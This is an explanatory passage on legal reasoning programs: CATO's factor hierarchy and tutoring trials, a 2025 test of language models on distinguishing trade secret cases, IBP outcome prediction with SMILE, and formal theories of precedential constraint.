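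Reasons can conflict within a single case. The defendant's agreement not to disclose the information (F4) is a reason to find an express confidentiality agreement, while the plaintiff's later waiver of confidentiality (F23) is a reason not to. When a case has both factors, the waiver cancels the agreement and the abstract factor does not apply. Other conflicts are harder to resolve. If the defendant deceived the plaintiff but also reverse-engineered the product, whether the defendant used questionable means may depend on facts that the list of factors leaves out.

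Some links in the hierarchy are strong and others weak, and CATO uses their strength to avoid implausible arguments. *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases* (Ashley and Aleven, 1997) explains that the program blocks an interpretation of a difference between cases when other factors strongly contradict the interpretation.

The hierarchy helps Mason's lawyer with another precedent, *Bryce v. Gladstone*, which the plaintiff also won. Wyner, Bench-Capon and Atkinson compare the two cases in *Towards Formalising Argumentation about Legal Cases*, using a simplified version of the hierarchy. In their coding, the distillery can draw three distinctions between the cases.

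The distillery can point out that the defendant in *Bryce* had agreed not to disclose the secret, while the distillery had made no such promise to Mason. Mason's lawyer can downplay this distinction. An agreement matters partly because it shows an effort to keep the information secret, and Mason's security measures show the same thing. The two factors are siblings, meaning they support the same abstract factor, so one can substitute for the other. An agreement also shows that the defendant had notice of confidentiality, but the sales agent's knowledge that the formula was secret can show this too.

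The distillery can also say that Mason's recipe, unlike Bryce's information, was open to reverse engineering. Under the rules of Wyner and colleagues, Mason's lawyer can cancel this distinction by answering that nobody else made the drink, because both factors bear on whether the information was available elsewhere and they favour opposite sides. The reply is weak, since a drink can be the only one of its kind and still be easy to analyse. Two factors with the same parent in the hierarchy are relevant to the same question, but they may not matter equally.

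Finally, the products in *Bryce* were identical, a factor that Wyner and colleagues do not list for Mason. This factor bears on whether the defendant used the plaintiff's information. None of Mason's other favourable factors does, so Mason's lawyer has no related factor to offer in its place, and the distillery can emphasise the distinction.

However, Desai and Ashley's list for the same case includes identical products, because the distillery had marketed the same kind of cocktail. With that coding, the two cases share the factor, and the distillery loses the only distinction that Mason can't explain away.

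### The eight argument moves

Aleven's 1997 dissertation lists eight moves from which CATO builds its arguments:

- Compare the new case with a past case that had a favourable outcome.
- Distinguish a past case that had an unfavourable outcome.
- Downplay the significance of a distinction.
- Emphasise the significance of a distinction.
- Cite a favourable case to emphasise strengths.
- Cite a favourable case to show that weaknesses are not fatal.
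- Answer an opponent's case with a counterexample that is more on point.
- Answer an opponent's case with a counterexample that is equally on point.

Most of these argument moves come from HYPO, but downplaying and emphasising distinctions required CATO's factor hierarchy. Like HYPO, CATO does not decide who should win, although researchers later tested how well a version of it predicted outcomes.

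The *Motorola* problem illustrates a more on-point counterexample. The plaintiff can cite *Aries*, where the plaintiff won and which shares two factors with *Motorola*, an agreement not to disclose and security measures. The defendant can answer with *Eaton*, where the defendant won. *Eaton* shares both of those factors and three more: the agreement was not specific, the defendant did independent research, and competitors already knew the information.

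CATO's rules allow the plaintiff to distinguish *Eaton* because reverse engineering was possible there but not in *Motorola*. Students in the 1995 trial made the better argument that if competitors already know something, it hardly matters whether they could also discover it by taking the product apart. Aleven and Ashley found between four and ten such uses of outside knowledge in each recorded session.

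Another student used the case base to test a theory that security measures become irrelevant once the secret is out. The student predicted that defendants would win every case in which the plaintiff had taken such measures but had told outsiders the secret or had competitors who knew it. To the student's surprise, a search found exceptions, and the student used one to refine the theory. The student came up with the theory without CATO's help, but CATO's coded cases made the prediction easy to check.

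### What students learned

CATO was still under development during the 1995 trial. It had 45 cases and tools for searching and comparing them, but it did not yet tutor students by itself. Of the 17 first-semester law students who took part, seven worked in pairs with CATO for two sessions of two hours, with Ashley as tutor and Aleven typing in their searches. The other ten spent the same time in a class that analysed the same two problems with Westlaw, a commercial database of court opinions.

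All the students took a written test before and after the instruction. Aleven and Ashley also mixed answers that CATO had generated with the students' answers, without telling the graders. The scores are percentages of the maximum.

| | Making arguments, before | Making arguments, after | Whole test, before | Whole test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven students taught with CATO | 52 | 41 | 45 | 42 |
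| Ten students taught in class | 56 | 46 | 50 | 45 |
| CATO's own answers | 68 | 78 | – | – |

The lower scores after instruction don't mean students got worse, because the two tests differed in difficulty and had different graders. The classroom group did slightly better on both tests, but the difference was not statistically significant. Aleven and Ashley concluded that teaching with CATO was as good as classroom teaching. But with only 17 students, the trial could easily have missed a real difference, and it can't separate the effect of the program from the effect of having its co-designer as a personal tutor.

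CATO's own answers scored higher than any student's. This suggests that students could learn something from its model of argument, although Aleven and Ashley concede that the graders may only have preferred the answers because they were better organised or because they were printed.

A later version of CATO tutored students without Ashley's help. Aleven and Ashley (1997), in *Evaluating a learning environment for case-based argumentation skills*, tested it for three weeks in a legal writing course for first-year students. A highly experienced instructor taught the control group in small groups. The CATO students made statistically significant gains in basic argument skills, about as large as the control group's. That is a good result for a program, since few students get small-group teaching from such an instructor.

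The students then wrote a legal memo, a longer piece that analyses a problem and draws on several cases. CATO had prepared them for this less well than the instructor had. In *An Intelligent Learning Environment for Case-Based Argumentation*, Aleven blames the way the program breaks argument into components and teaches each with examples. Students practised the components but not how to combine them, so Aleven recommends including the full complexity from the start.

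CATO's own performance suggests a further explanation. In blind grading, its answers were among the best in the class on the test of argument skills but below average on the memo. If the model could not produce a good memo, a different order of lessons might not have been enough.

Desai and Ashley kept the content but changed the presentation. In their version, CATO-Dial, the student plays the fictional lawyer Perry Mason, who represents the distillery in the *Lemonade* case. If the student picks the wrong differences, the opposing lawyer uses them to argue for the plaintiff, the judge agrees, and Mason's assistant, Della Street, whispers a hint. If the student picks the right ones, the opposing lawyer can only mumble that *Boeing* is not the only case in the brief.

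The trial began in June 2000 with 45 undergraduates who were about to enter law school. Desai and Ashley randomly assigned them to the courtroom version or the original. The students attended eight two-hour sessions over about a month, but the teaching differed between the groups only in the last two sessions. Each question on the final test was worth ten points.

| Question | Courtroom version | Original version |
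|---|---|---|
| 1. Make and answer arguments | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| 2. Make and answer arguments | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| 3. Define relevant similarity and difference | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| 4. Criticise an argument | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| 5. Argue about a problem recalled from memory | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| 6. Argue about fair use in copyright law | 6.4 | 2.0 |

Only the difference on question 6 was statistically significant. Desai and Ashley call question 5 nearly significant, with a p-value of 0.052, but the test statistic they print corresponds to a p-value of about 0.18. The copyright result is still interesting because it concerns a field of law the students had not studied with CATO. A large gap there suggests that the courtroom group had learned something general about distinguishing cases.

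The final scores come from only 22 of the 45 students. The courtroom group kept 15 of its 22 members, while the other group kept 7 of 23. The rest had dropped out or not done enough work in the last two sessions. The students who remained had similar scores on the first test, but they may have differed in persistence or interest, so the random assignment no longer ensures a fair comparison. The courtroom version may also have kept more students working, which would be a separate benefit.

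### Language models on the same task

Zhang and colleagues based their October 2025 test of six language models, *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, on CATO's lesson in distinguishing cases. The models had no trouble listing distinctions, but two harder tasks required them to use the factor hierarchy, which the researchers supplied as a text diagram.

The test counts a distinction as significant if one side can emphasise it and the other cannot downplay it. In one example, the plaintiff in the precedent had no security measures and lost. The plaintiff in the new case also has no security measures and has waived confidentiality, but the defendant knew that the information was confidential. The waiver is not a distinction, because it makes the new case better for the defendant, who won the precedent. The defendant's knowledge is a distinction, and it supports the conclusion that the defendant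 had notice of confidentiality. Nothing else in either case supports that conclusion, so the distinction is significant.

Each task had 253 artificial pairs of cases. In one task, the models had to decide whether a given distinction could be emphasised and whether it could be downplayed. In the other, they had to find every significant distinction between the two cases.

| Model | Judging one distinction | Finding all significant distinctions |
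|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 79% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B, non-thinking version | 30% | 0% |

In the last column, one missing or extra factor makes the whole answer wrong. This strict scoring alone does not seem to explain GPT-5's drop from 92 to 23 percent. With four factors in each case, there can be at most eight distinctions, and a model that judged each one independently with 92 percent accuracy would still get about half of the answers completely right. The comparison is rough because the two tasks used separately generated cases, but it suggests that the models followed the rules less reliably when they had to apply them repeatedly.

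For example, gpt-oss-120b wrongly called identical products a significant distinction because it found nothing else in the precedent that bore on improper means. But the precedent's defendant had used invasive techniques. The model missed that, in the hierarchy, this factor supports questionable means, which in turn supports improper means.

The paper's title refers to the finding that most of the models wrote longer reasoning when they got an answer wrong. On single distinctions, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens (the word fragments that models process) for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not follow the pattern. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models get caught in unproductive loops, but hard problems would also lead to longer reasoning and more mistakes. Extended reasoning helped overall, as a comparison of the two versions of Qwen3 shows, and the model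 that used the most tokens did best on the hardest task.

The answer key is based on the researchers' own version of CATO's rules, so the scores measure how closely a model follows those rules. They do not show whether a judge would find the same distinctions important. The models also received cases already coded as factors, so they did not have to identify the factors themselves.

These scores, too, come from 2025 models and are a poor guide to what the leading models of late 2026 can do. A model that can run code could also write a program to apply the rules, as the researchers did to produce the answer key.

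## Issue-Based Prediction: forecasting outcomes from cases

Issue-Based Prediction, or IBP, forecasts which side will win a trade secret dispute. Stefanie Brüninghaus, another of Ashley's students, built it with him at Pittsburgh, and *Predicting Outcomes of Case-Based Legal Arguments* (Brüninghaus and Ashley, 2003) introduced it. IBP starts from the same coded factors as CATO, but it splits the dispute into separate legal questions and uses precedents only for the questions where the factors conflict. HYPO and CATO compare whole cases, so they often find good precedents for both sides and leave the choice to the user.

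### From the Restatement to five issues

The questions come from the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American case law that many courts have adopted. Grabmair (2016) explains in *Modeling Purposive Legal Argumentation and Case Outcome Prediction Using Argument Schemes* that the Restatement's commentary gives no exact definition of a trade secret, only considerations such as how widely outsiders know the information and how hard it would be to obtain it by proper means.

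Brüninghaus and Ashley arranged the Restatement's conditions in a logical model. The plaintiff wins only if all of the following hold:

- The information was valuable.
- The plaintiff made efforts to keep it secret.
- The defendant misappropriated it, either by getting it through improper means or by using it in breach of a confidential relationship.

IBP has five issues to settle. Two of them, value and secrecy, determine whether the information was a trade secret. Misappropriation involves up to three others (improper means, use and confidential relationship). These issues are close to CATO's five, but IBP splits the trade-secret question in two and has no issue for ownership. The Restatement has no firm rule for any of IBP's five issues, so IBP settles them with factors. For example, security measures bear on secrecy and a bribe bears on improper means. An agreement not to disclose bears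 on both secrecy and confidential relationship.

Grabmair, whose later system VJAP uses a variant of IBP's model, explains how to handle an issue on which a case has no factors. The coders worked from court opinions, which mostly discuss the facts that mattered to the litigation. If an opinion doesn't mention value, secrecy or use, the defendant probably conceded the point, so the plaintiff wins that issue. If it mentions only one of improper means and a confidential relationship, the missing one counts for the defendant, because the plaintiff has to prove wrongdoing. But if it mentions neither, Grabmair assumes in VJAP that nobody disputed the wrongdoing and that the parties fought over whether there was a secret.

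### The algorithm

IBP takes the factors of a new case and works through these steps:

1. Identify the issues that the factors raise. An issue with only weak factors does not count as raised.
2. If all the factors on an issue favour the same side, give that side the issue.
3. If they conflict, retrieve every past case that has all of the new case's factors on that issue. Form the hypothesis that the side that won most of these cases will win the issue.
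4. If that side won all of them, accept the hypothesis. If there are exceptions, try to explain each one away with a knock-out factor, and abstain on the issue if this fails.
5. If step 3 finds no past cases, broaden the search and test again. If that is impossible, abstain.
6. Combine the results for the issues according to the logical model.

IBP uses knock-out factors and weak factors to account for some factors mattering more than others. In the definition Bench-Capon quotes, a knock-out factor represents behaviour that trade secret law plainly forbids or encourages, and the side it favours is at least 80 percent likelier to win than usual. For a side that wins half of all cases, this would mean winning at least 90 percent of those with the factor. With a weak factor, the increase is less than 20 percent. Disclosure in negotiations and the mere possibility of reverse engineering are both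 weak factors.

Suppose a plaintiff is the only maker of a product, but public sources contain the information behind it. These two factors conflict on the issue of value. IBP finds four past cases with both factors, and plaintiffs won three of them. In the fourth, the plaintiff had taken no security measures, which is a knock-out factor for the defendant. That plaintiff may well have lost on secrecy rather than value. If the new plaintiff did take security measures, IBP can disregard that exception and predict that the plaintiff will win on value.

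The list of knock-out factors has varied. Ashley and Brüninghaus (2009), in *Automatically classifying case texts and predicting outcomes*, name six. Two favour the plaintiff: the defendant saved time or money by using the information, or used deception. The other four favour the defendant: independent research, a lack of security measures, competitors who already knew the information, and disclosure in a public forum. Grabmair's list for the defendant replaces independent research with a waiver of confidentiality. A later open-source version keeps only public disclosure and the lack of security measures. The builders choose the factors partly by judgment, and their choice affects which precedents the program may ignore.

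*Issue-Based Prediction Basics*, a guide to the open-source version, explains that the program broadens a search by dropping the plaintiff's factors on the issue one at a time and looking for precedents again. If plaintiffs have won without a certain advantage, a plaintiff who has it should win a fortiori. The program predicts that the plaintiff will win the issue only if every one of these searches favors the plaintiff.

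A 1980 Massachusetts case, *Dynamics Research v. Analytic Sciences*, is small enough to work through by hand. The plaintiff was the only maker of its product, took security measures and had a nondisclosure agreement with the defendant. But the agreement did not specify which information was confidential, and the plaintiff had disclosed its information in a public forum. The table is based on the record of IBP's forecast that Grabmair reproduces.

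| Issue | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Precedents found | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential relationship | Agreement not to disclose | – | None needed | Plaintiff |
| Secrecy | Agreement not to disclose; security measures | Public disclosure | *Motorola*, *Jostens*, *Hallmark* and *CMI*, all won by defendants | Defendant |
| Value | Only maker of the product | Public disclosure | *National Rejectors*, won by the defendant | Defendant |

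The plaintiff needs to win on both value and secrecy, and IBP decides both issues for the defendant. It therefore forecasts a win for the defendant, which was the result. The vague wording of the agreement does not affect the forecast, because IBP does not connect that factor to any issue.

The forecast on value rests on one doubtful precedent, *National Rejectors*, a dispute over coin-changing equipment. The plaintiff had taken no security measures and had told outsiders about its product. According to a published summary that Ashley and Brüninghaus quote, the company had not considered the information a trade secret, and there had been no warning against using it. Those points concern secrecy, so the case may be weak evidence about value. IBP uses it anyway because it has the right two factors and the defendant won overall. IBP has data on who won each past case, but not on who won each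 issue. That limitation does not affect the predicted outcome here, because losing on secrecy alone is enough to defeat the plaintiff.

### How IBP compared with other programs

Brüninghaus and Ashley tested IBP by having it predict the outcome of each case in the collection from all the others. They gave the same task to versions of HYPO and CATO, several machine-learning programs, and a version of IBP that had the logical model but no precedents. Bench-Capon reports the results.

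| Program | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, of all cases | Right, of cases answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 170 | 15 | 1 | 91.4% | 91.9% |
| Naive Bayes (a statistical classifier) | 161 | 25 | 0 | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| CATO | 152 | 19 | 22 | 77.8% | 88.8% |
| IBP's rules without precedents | 99 | 15 | 38 | 72.6% | 86.8% |
| HYPO | 127 | 9 | 50 | 68.3% | 93.4% |

The case counts are inconsistent. Bench-Capon's text describes a collection of 184 cases, 148 from CATO and 36 new ones, but the rows for IBP, Naive Bayes and HYPO each add up to 186. *Issue-Based Prediction Basics* also gives 186, so that number is probably right. The CATO row adds up to 193. CATO's score is 78.0 percent (145 of 186) if the mistake is in its number of right answers, or 78.8 percent if all three of its counts are correct.

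The error in the row for rules without precedents matters more, because that row is the baseline for measuring what precedents contribute. Its counts total only 152, of which 99, or 65 percent, are right answers. The printed 72.6 percent would fit 135 right answers out of 186. Adding precedents therefore raised accuracy by about 19 points if the percentage is correct, or about 26 if the counts are. Much of the gain seems to come from answering more cases. Without precedents the program cannot settle an issue on which the factors conflict, and it abstained 38 times, compared with once when it had them.

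HYPO and CATO were at a disadvantage because they were not designed to predict outcomes, and the test counts an abstention as a failure. HYPO was right on about 93 percent of the cases it answered, slightly more than IBP, but the two figures are not directly comparable because HYPO abstained on 50 cases that were probably harder than the rest. A fair comparison would score IBP on the same 136 cases that HYPO answered. If random guessing had got half of the other 50 right, HYPO's overall accuracy would have been 82 percent.

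The closest competitor, a program that learned rules from the cases, got 88 percent right. IBP led it by six or seven cases. Brüninghaus and Ashley report that the differences between IBP and its competitors are statistically significant. The test was easier than real forecasting in one respect, because IBP could use every case except the one it was predicting, including cases decided years later.

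### Getting factors out of text

IBP takes factors as input, but a lawyer with a new dispute starts with documents. In *Toward Adding Knowledge to Learning Algorithms for Indexing Legal Cases*, Brüninghaus and Ashley say the cost of coding cases by hand has slowed the development and wider use of case-based legal programs. They built a companion program, SMILE (Smart Index Learner), to find the factors automatically and pass them to IBP.

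SMILE worked on short summaries of the facts rather than full opinions. The summaries used the courts' own language but did not mention the outcome. A nearest-neighbour classifier worked best. It compares new text with examples that people have labelled and gives it the labels of the most similar ones.

Wording alone can mislead such a program, because two sentences about the same conduct, such as bribing another company's engineer, may share few words if the companies are in different industries. Brüninghaus and Ashley therefore replaced the names of parties and products with their roles in the dispute, such as plaintiff or defendant. They also tried patterns taken from a grammatical analysis of the sentences, and both changes improved the results. They had software for replacing the names, but in the tests they did it by hand so that software errors would not affect the scores. The text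 given to SMILE had therefore already been summarised and partly interpreted by people.

According to Bench-Capon, forecast accuracy fell from 91 percent to about 70 percent when SMILE supplied the factors. Ashley and Brüninghaus themselves describe SMILE's results as much weaker than IBP's, but they believed the combination of SMILE and IBP was the first program to reason automatically about the texts of legal cases.

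Summaries that left out necessary facts were one source of error. In *Surgidev v. Eye Technology*, the opinion showed that employees whom the plaintiff was suing had signed nondisclosure agreements. The summary's writer did not mention that these employees were defendants, so a reader could not tell that a defendant had signed one.

Full opinions would have been harder still. They mix the facts with the history of the lawsuit, discuss hypothetical facts, quote other documents at length, and report the rulings in earlier cases in much the same words as the ruling in the present one. An opinion can also support two factors that seem to exclude each other, as when a court describes the precautions a company took and then the many it neglected. The coders chose whichever factor the court seemed to emphasise when they coded cases for IBP, but kept both for SMILE.

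Large language models can handle much of what SMILE could not. They can keep track of which company is the defendant without anyone replacing the names first, and they can infer facts that a text only implies. But recent experiments on trade secret factors do not measure how well the models would code a real opinion, because Zhang and colleagues supplied the factors in advance and Zhang and Ashley used short invented passages. A proper test would compare a model's coding of full opinions with that of several lawyers, then run IBP on both sets of factors to show how much of the lost 20 points a current model can recover.

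Better reading would not remove every disagreement. The law students who disputed the bribe in *Motorola* understood the summary but disagreed with the coder on a legal judgment.

### Strength and magnitude

The results for IBP became a benchmark for later programs, but most of the coded cases never became available to other researchers. Latifa Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues had only 32 cases for testing ANGELIC, a method for turning knowledge of a body of case law into a program. To use it, people study the precedents and write explicit conditions for accepting each conclusion in a hierarchy like CATO's. The program applies these conditions and can explain its answer by naming the issue and factors that decided it.

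A version of ANGELIC based on CATO's analysis predicted 25 of the 32 cases correctly, and two later versions each predicted 31 (97 percent). These figures cannot establish that ANGELIC forecasts better than IBP, because a single case changes the score by about three percentage points and the 32 cases may have been easier or harder than the full collection.

Grabmair's VJAP connects each factor to its effects on one or more of four interests: the plaintiff's interests in property and in confidentiality, and the public's interests in fair competition and in the use of public information. In *Dynamics*, for instance, disclosure in a public forum counts as giving up both of the plaintiff's interests. VJAP learns a numerical weight for each of these effects from past cases. It can then generate arguments that a plaintiff's strength on one issue makes up for weakness on another, and it does not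 need hand-picked knock-out factors. Grabmair found its accuracy promising compared with that of machine-learning programs, but the case base was too small for a rigorous statistical test.

A weight is the importance of a kind of fact, and a magnitude is how much of it is present in a case. VJAP still uses CATO's factors, so it has weights but no magnitudes. Bench-Capon describes some of Al-Abdulkarim's later work as part of a revival of HYPO's dimensions, which brings magnitudes back. He also notes that a knock-out factor resembles the extreme end of a dimension. In the car search example, an immediate threat to the President's life might be so urgent that no warrant would be needed, however strong the expectation of privacy.

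Between the extremes, a program that uses magnitudes needs more than a list of factors, because someone has to decide where a dimension stops favouring one side and how much urgency makes up for a given loss of privacy. Bench-Capon draws the boundary as a straight line that trades the two evenly, but notes that it could also be a curve. Several such boundaries will often fit a few dozen precedents but classify some new cases differently. HYPO avoided choosing a boundary by arguing about which side a case was on, but a program that has to give an answer must choose one.

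### What a correct forecast proves

IBP's 91 percent score measures how often it agreed with the courts that decided these cases. If the courts had consistently favoured large companies over departing employees, a program could score just as well by reproducing that preference. The score also treats all 15 of IBP's disagreements with the courts as errors, even if the court misapplied the law in some of those cases.

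In law, *stare decisis* gives agreement with past courts some force of its own, but IBP does not apply that doctrine. The open-source version records only each past case's factors and winner, so it does not distinguish binding precedents from others. A ruling by a state's highest court counts no more than a trial court's decision in another state. When precedents conflict, the original algorithm starts from whichever side won more often.

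The facts that IBP receives are also a problem, because they come from opinions that judges wrote after reaching a decision. Ashley and Brüninghaus acknowledge that their method assumes courts adequately disclose the facts that favour the losing side, and that legal scholars disagree about whether courts do. If judges leave out such facts, outcomes will look more predictable than they were. Assuming that the defendant conceded an issue because the opinion doesn't mention it adds to this effect, since no opinion exists before a trial.

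The same difficulty affects a program that made news in Britain in 2016 by forecasting decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with 79 percent accuracy. Bench-Capon notes that the program used the text of the published judgments because the parties' applications and briefs were unavailable.

Ashley and Brüninghaus (2006), in *Computer Models for Legal Prediction*, consider it risky to rely on such forecasts when, for example, estimating what a case should settle for. They argue that people should judge a prediction program by its explanations as well as its accuracy. IBP shows the user the precedents that went against its hypothesis and explains why it set them aside. A lawyer who finds those explanations weak can argue that the court should follow one of those precedents.

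## How far past decisions bind the next one

HYPO and CATO build arguments from precedents, and IBP forecasts outcomes, but none determines when past decisions leave a court only one option. From the 1990s onward, researchers used factors like CATO's to define this condition, which they call precedential constraint. An exact definition lets one count how many new cases a set of precedents settles and how many it leaves open.

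### From cases to rules

Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor took the first step in *Modelling reasoning with precedents in a formal dialogue game* (1998). They turned each case into a rule for each side and a priority between the two rules. In *Boeing v. Sierracin*, for example, five factors favoured the plaintiff and two favoured the defendant, which gives:

- If all five of the plaintiff's factors are present, decide for the plaintiff.
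- If both of the defendant's factors are present, decide for the defendant.
- The first rule has priority over the second, because Boeing won.

Bench-Capon recalls that many researchers had treated rules and cases as rival approaches, with Europeans mostly favouring rules and Americans cases. Once precedents were translated into rules, a rule-based program could use them too.

The translation assumes that an extra factor for one side never weakens that side. Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Factors, Issues and Values*, give a counterexample about a jogger called Henry. Heat and rain are each a reason for him not to jog, but together they are a reason to jog, because he likes running in the rain on a hot day. CATO's factors do not combine in this way, and anyone who writes a new list of factors has to avoid ones that do.

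Under this assumption, *Boeing* determines the outcome of every a fortiori case: the plaintiff must win any dispute that has all five factors that favoured Boeing and no factors favouring the defendant beyond the two in that case. To cover more cases, Prakken and Sartor let a party broaden a rule by dropping some of its conditions while keeping its priority. For example, a plaintiff might drop the condition that the defendant used restricted materials. But that factor was present in *Boeing*, so the broader rule has no authority until a judge accepts it. The user has to tell the program whether the missing factor blocks the argument.

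### What a precedent binds a court to do

The legal theorist Larry Alexander had already distinguished three models of precedent. On the natural model, a court looks for the right answer and treats a past decision as one more thing to consider. On the rule model, the earlier court laid down a rule, and later courts must apply it without narrowing it or distinguishing the new case. On the result model, a precedent controls only a fortiori cases, as Prakken and Sartor's rules do before anyone broadens them.

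Alexander favoured the rule model, but it forbids distinguishing, which common-law courts do all the time. The result model allows distinguishing but ignores the court's reasons, so a judge who thought one fact decisive binds later courts no more than a judge who relied on ten.

John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, developed an account between these two, now known as the reason model. A court's rule can rest on just some of the winning side's factors, which are then taken to outweigh all of the losing side's factors together. If the court in *Boeing* held that the agreement not to disclose alone outweighed both of the defendant's factors, later courts have to respect that ranking.

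The definitions go as follows:

- A decision ranks the factors in the winner's rule above all the loser's factors in that case. Any set that includes the rule's factors therefore outranks any set drawn from those loser's factors.
- A case base is inconsistent if it ranks one set of factors above another and also ranks the second above the first.
- A court may decide a new case for either side if it can do so by some rule that keeps the case base consistent. If only one side can win in this way, the decision is forced.

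If the case base is consistent, a precedent forces the outcome of a new case when the new case has every factor in the winner's rule and no factor for the losing side that was absent from the precedent. A lawyer can therefore distinguish the precedent by pointing to a factor in the rule that the new case lacks, or to an additional factor that favors the side that lost the precedent.

Horty also proved that this account allows the same decisions as a more traditional one. In the traditional account, a later court may add conditions to an old rule, as long as the narrower rule still gives the right result in the cases that relied on it. Courts can keep amending their rules this way and still be bound by the rankings in their past decisions.

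### An example with three factors a side

Bench-Capon explains the difference between narrow and broad rules with an imaginary field of law that has six factors, three for each side. The plaintiff's factors could be security measures, an agreement not to disclose and deception by the defendant. The defendant's could be disclosure in negotiations, disclosure to outsiders and the possibility of reverse engineering. Each side can have one or more of its factors in seven different combinations, so there are 49 possible disputes in which both sides have something to argue.

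Suppose the first case has all six factors and the plaintiff wins. On the narrow reading, the plaintiff's three factors together outweigh the defendant's three. That settles the seven disputes in which the plaintiff has all three factors, whichever factors the defendant has, but none in which the plaintiff has only two.

If the court rested its decision on deception alone, then deception outweighs every factor that could favor the defendant, and the plaintiff must win all 28 disputes in which the defendant used deception. The other 21 disputes could still go either way.

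A second court then hears one of these disputes. The plaintiff took security measures and had an agreement but disclosed the information in negotiations, and the court decides for the defendant. Disclosure in negotiations now outweighs those two factors for the plaintiff, whether one or both are present, which settles another 12 disputes.

| Decisions so far | Plaintiff must win | Defendant must win | Open |
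|---|---|---|---|
| Six-factor case, narrow reading | 7 | 0 | 42 |
| Six-factor case, decided on deception alone | 28 | 0 | 21 |
| The same, plus the second decision | 28 | 12 | 9 |

Nine disputes remain open after the second decision because they involve neither deception nor disclosure in negotiations. No court has yet compared an agreement with, for example, the possibility of reverse engineering. Bench-Capon's claim that the second decision would determine all later cases is therefore too strong.

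Earlier decisions can also limit which rule a court may use. If an earlier court had ruled for the defendant in a dispute where deception was the only factor favoring the plaintiff and disclosure in negotiations the only factor favoring the defendant, a court could still decide the six-factor case for the plaintiff, but not on deception alone. It would have to rely on the agreement, for example, or on deception and security measures together.

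Horty does not specify how to find the winner's rule in a real opinion. The obvious candidate is the *ratio decidendi*, the ground on which the court decided, but this is often hard to identify and to express in factors. The choice matters because, in the example, one reading of the decision settles seven disputes and another settles 28. Bench-Capon suggests that a later court might instead choose the rules afresh, as long as together they explain all the past decisions. Courts would then have much freedom while precedents are few, and less as they accumulate.

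Some precedents set a test instead of ranking factors. Adam Rigoni, who refined Horty's account, points to *Lemon v. Kurtzman*, in which the United States Supreme Court struck down state payments to religious schools. The case is important mainly for its three-part test of whether a law unconstitutionally establishes religion. A record of its factors and winner would leave out the test that later courts had to apply. Rigoni's version can represent such precedents, as well as cases that a court decided on several independent grounds.

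### Sixty-seven million comparisons

CATO has 13 factors for each side, so each side can have any of 8,192 sets of factors, counting the empty set. One side's set can be paired with the other's in 67,108,864 ways, but even IBP had only 186 cases.

A precedent settles its own pair of sets and also covers a fortiori cases. Logicians call this subsumption. On the narrow reading, *Boeing* settles every pair that adds any of the eight remaining plaintiff's factors or removes either of the two defendant's factors, which makes 1,024 pairs, or one in 65,536 of the total. If all 186 of IBP's cases settled this many without overlapping, they would cover less than 0.3 percent of the total. If the rule in *Boeing* rested on one factor, it would settle 16,384 pairs.

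The full count overstates the problem, since many of these combinations will never come to court. For example, no plaintiff can both have and lack security measures. *An empirical investigation of reasoning with legal cases through theory construction* (Chorley and Bench-Capon, 2005) lists 32 trade secret cases with between three and seven factors each. But there are still nearly a million combinations of three to seven factors.

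Subsumption does better on real disputes, which also tend to resemble one another. When each of the 32 cases is tested against the other 31 under the narrow reading, precedents force the recorded outcome in 13 and never force the wrong one, although Chorley and Bench-Capon had left out some cases that CATO's designer flagged as problematic. In another case, *Arco*, the plaintiff had no favourable factors, so there was nothing to compare. In the remaining 18, the precedents force neither outcome.

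Twelve of the 13 forced outcomes are wins for plaintiffs, and a single precedent, *Goldberg*, is enough to force 11 of them. The defendant in *Goldberg* knew that the information was confidential. That one factor outweighed three that favoured the defendant: the plaintiff had disclosed the information in negotiations, to outsiders and in a public forum. A precedent forces the most outcomes when few factors favoured the winner and many favoured the loser.

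Dividing a dispute into issues reduces the number of comparisons much further. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues suppose that each of IBP's five issues has three factors for each side. Each issue then needs 64 comparisons, so all five need only 320. This helps explain why IBP abstained only once in its test. The reduction depends on combining the issues by fixed logic. If a strong win on one issue could make up for a loss on another, courts would also have to compare combinations of issues.

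Scholars disagree about whether such intermediate conclusions can bind later courts. Bench-Capon has argued that those between the basic factors and the issues play no part in precedential constraint. Canavotto and Horty disagree in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, and have extended the reason model to hierarchies that contain intermediate factors.

### Purposes and values

In the 1990s, Donald Berman and Carole Hafner used three cases about wild animals to argue that comparing factors leaves out what the law is for. In *Pierson v. Post* (1805), one man was hunting a fox when another killed and took it, and the New York court let the second man keep it. In *Keeble v. Hickeringill* (1707), an English court ruled for a man who made his living luring ducks to a pond, after a neighbour frightened them away with gunfire. In *Young v. Hitchens* (1844), a fisherman had almost closed his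 net around a shoal of pilchards when a rival got in and caught them, and the court ruled for the rival.

None of the three plaintiffs had caught the animals. A program can record that Keeble was earning a living and the fox hunter was not, but the list of factors does not explain why this should matter. One explanation is that the law protects productive work. The law also needs a clear test of possession, to prevent lawsuits over every animal that escapes. In *Young*, the fisherman and his rival were both working, which may be why the court applied the clear test.

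Berman and Hafner also objected that HYPO ignored a case's date and procedural setting. It treated all its precedents alike, though they came from several states and ranged from 1845 to 1980. Courts in different periods may rank the purposes of the law differently, so an old decision can conflict with a new one even if neither court made a mistake. Researchers are still adding this context to the formal theory, as in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025).

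Bench-Capon and Sartor replied to the main objection in 2003 with a method for inferring purposes, which they call values, from the cases themselves. Each factor is tied to a value, which a court promotes by deciding for the side the factor favours. If a court prefers one set of factors to another, it reveals a preference between the values behind them. That preference can then be used to rank other factors that no court has compared.

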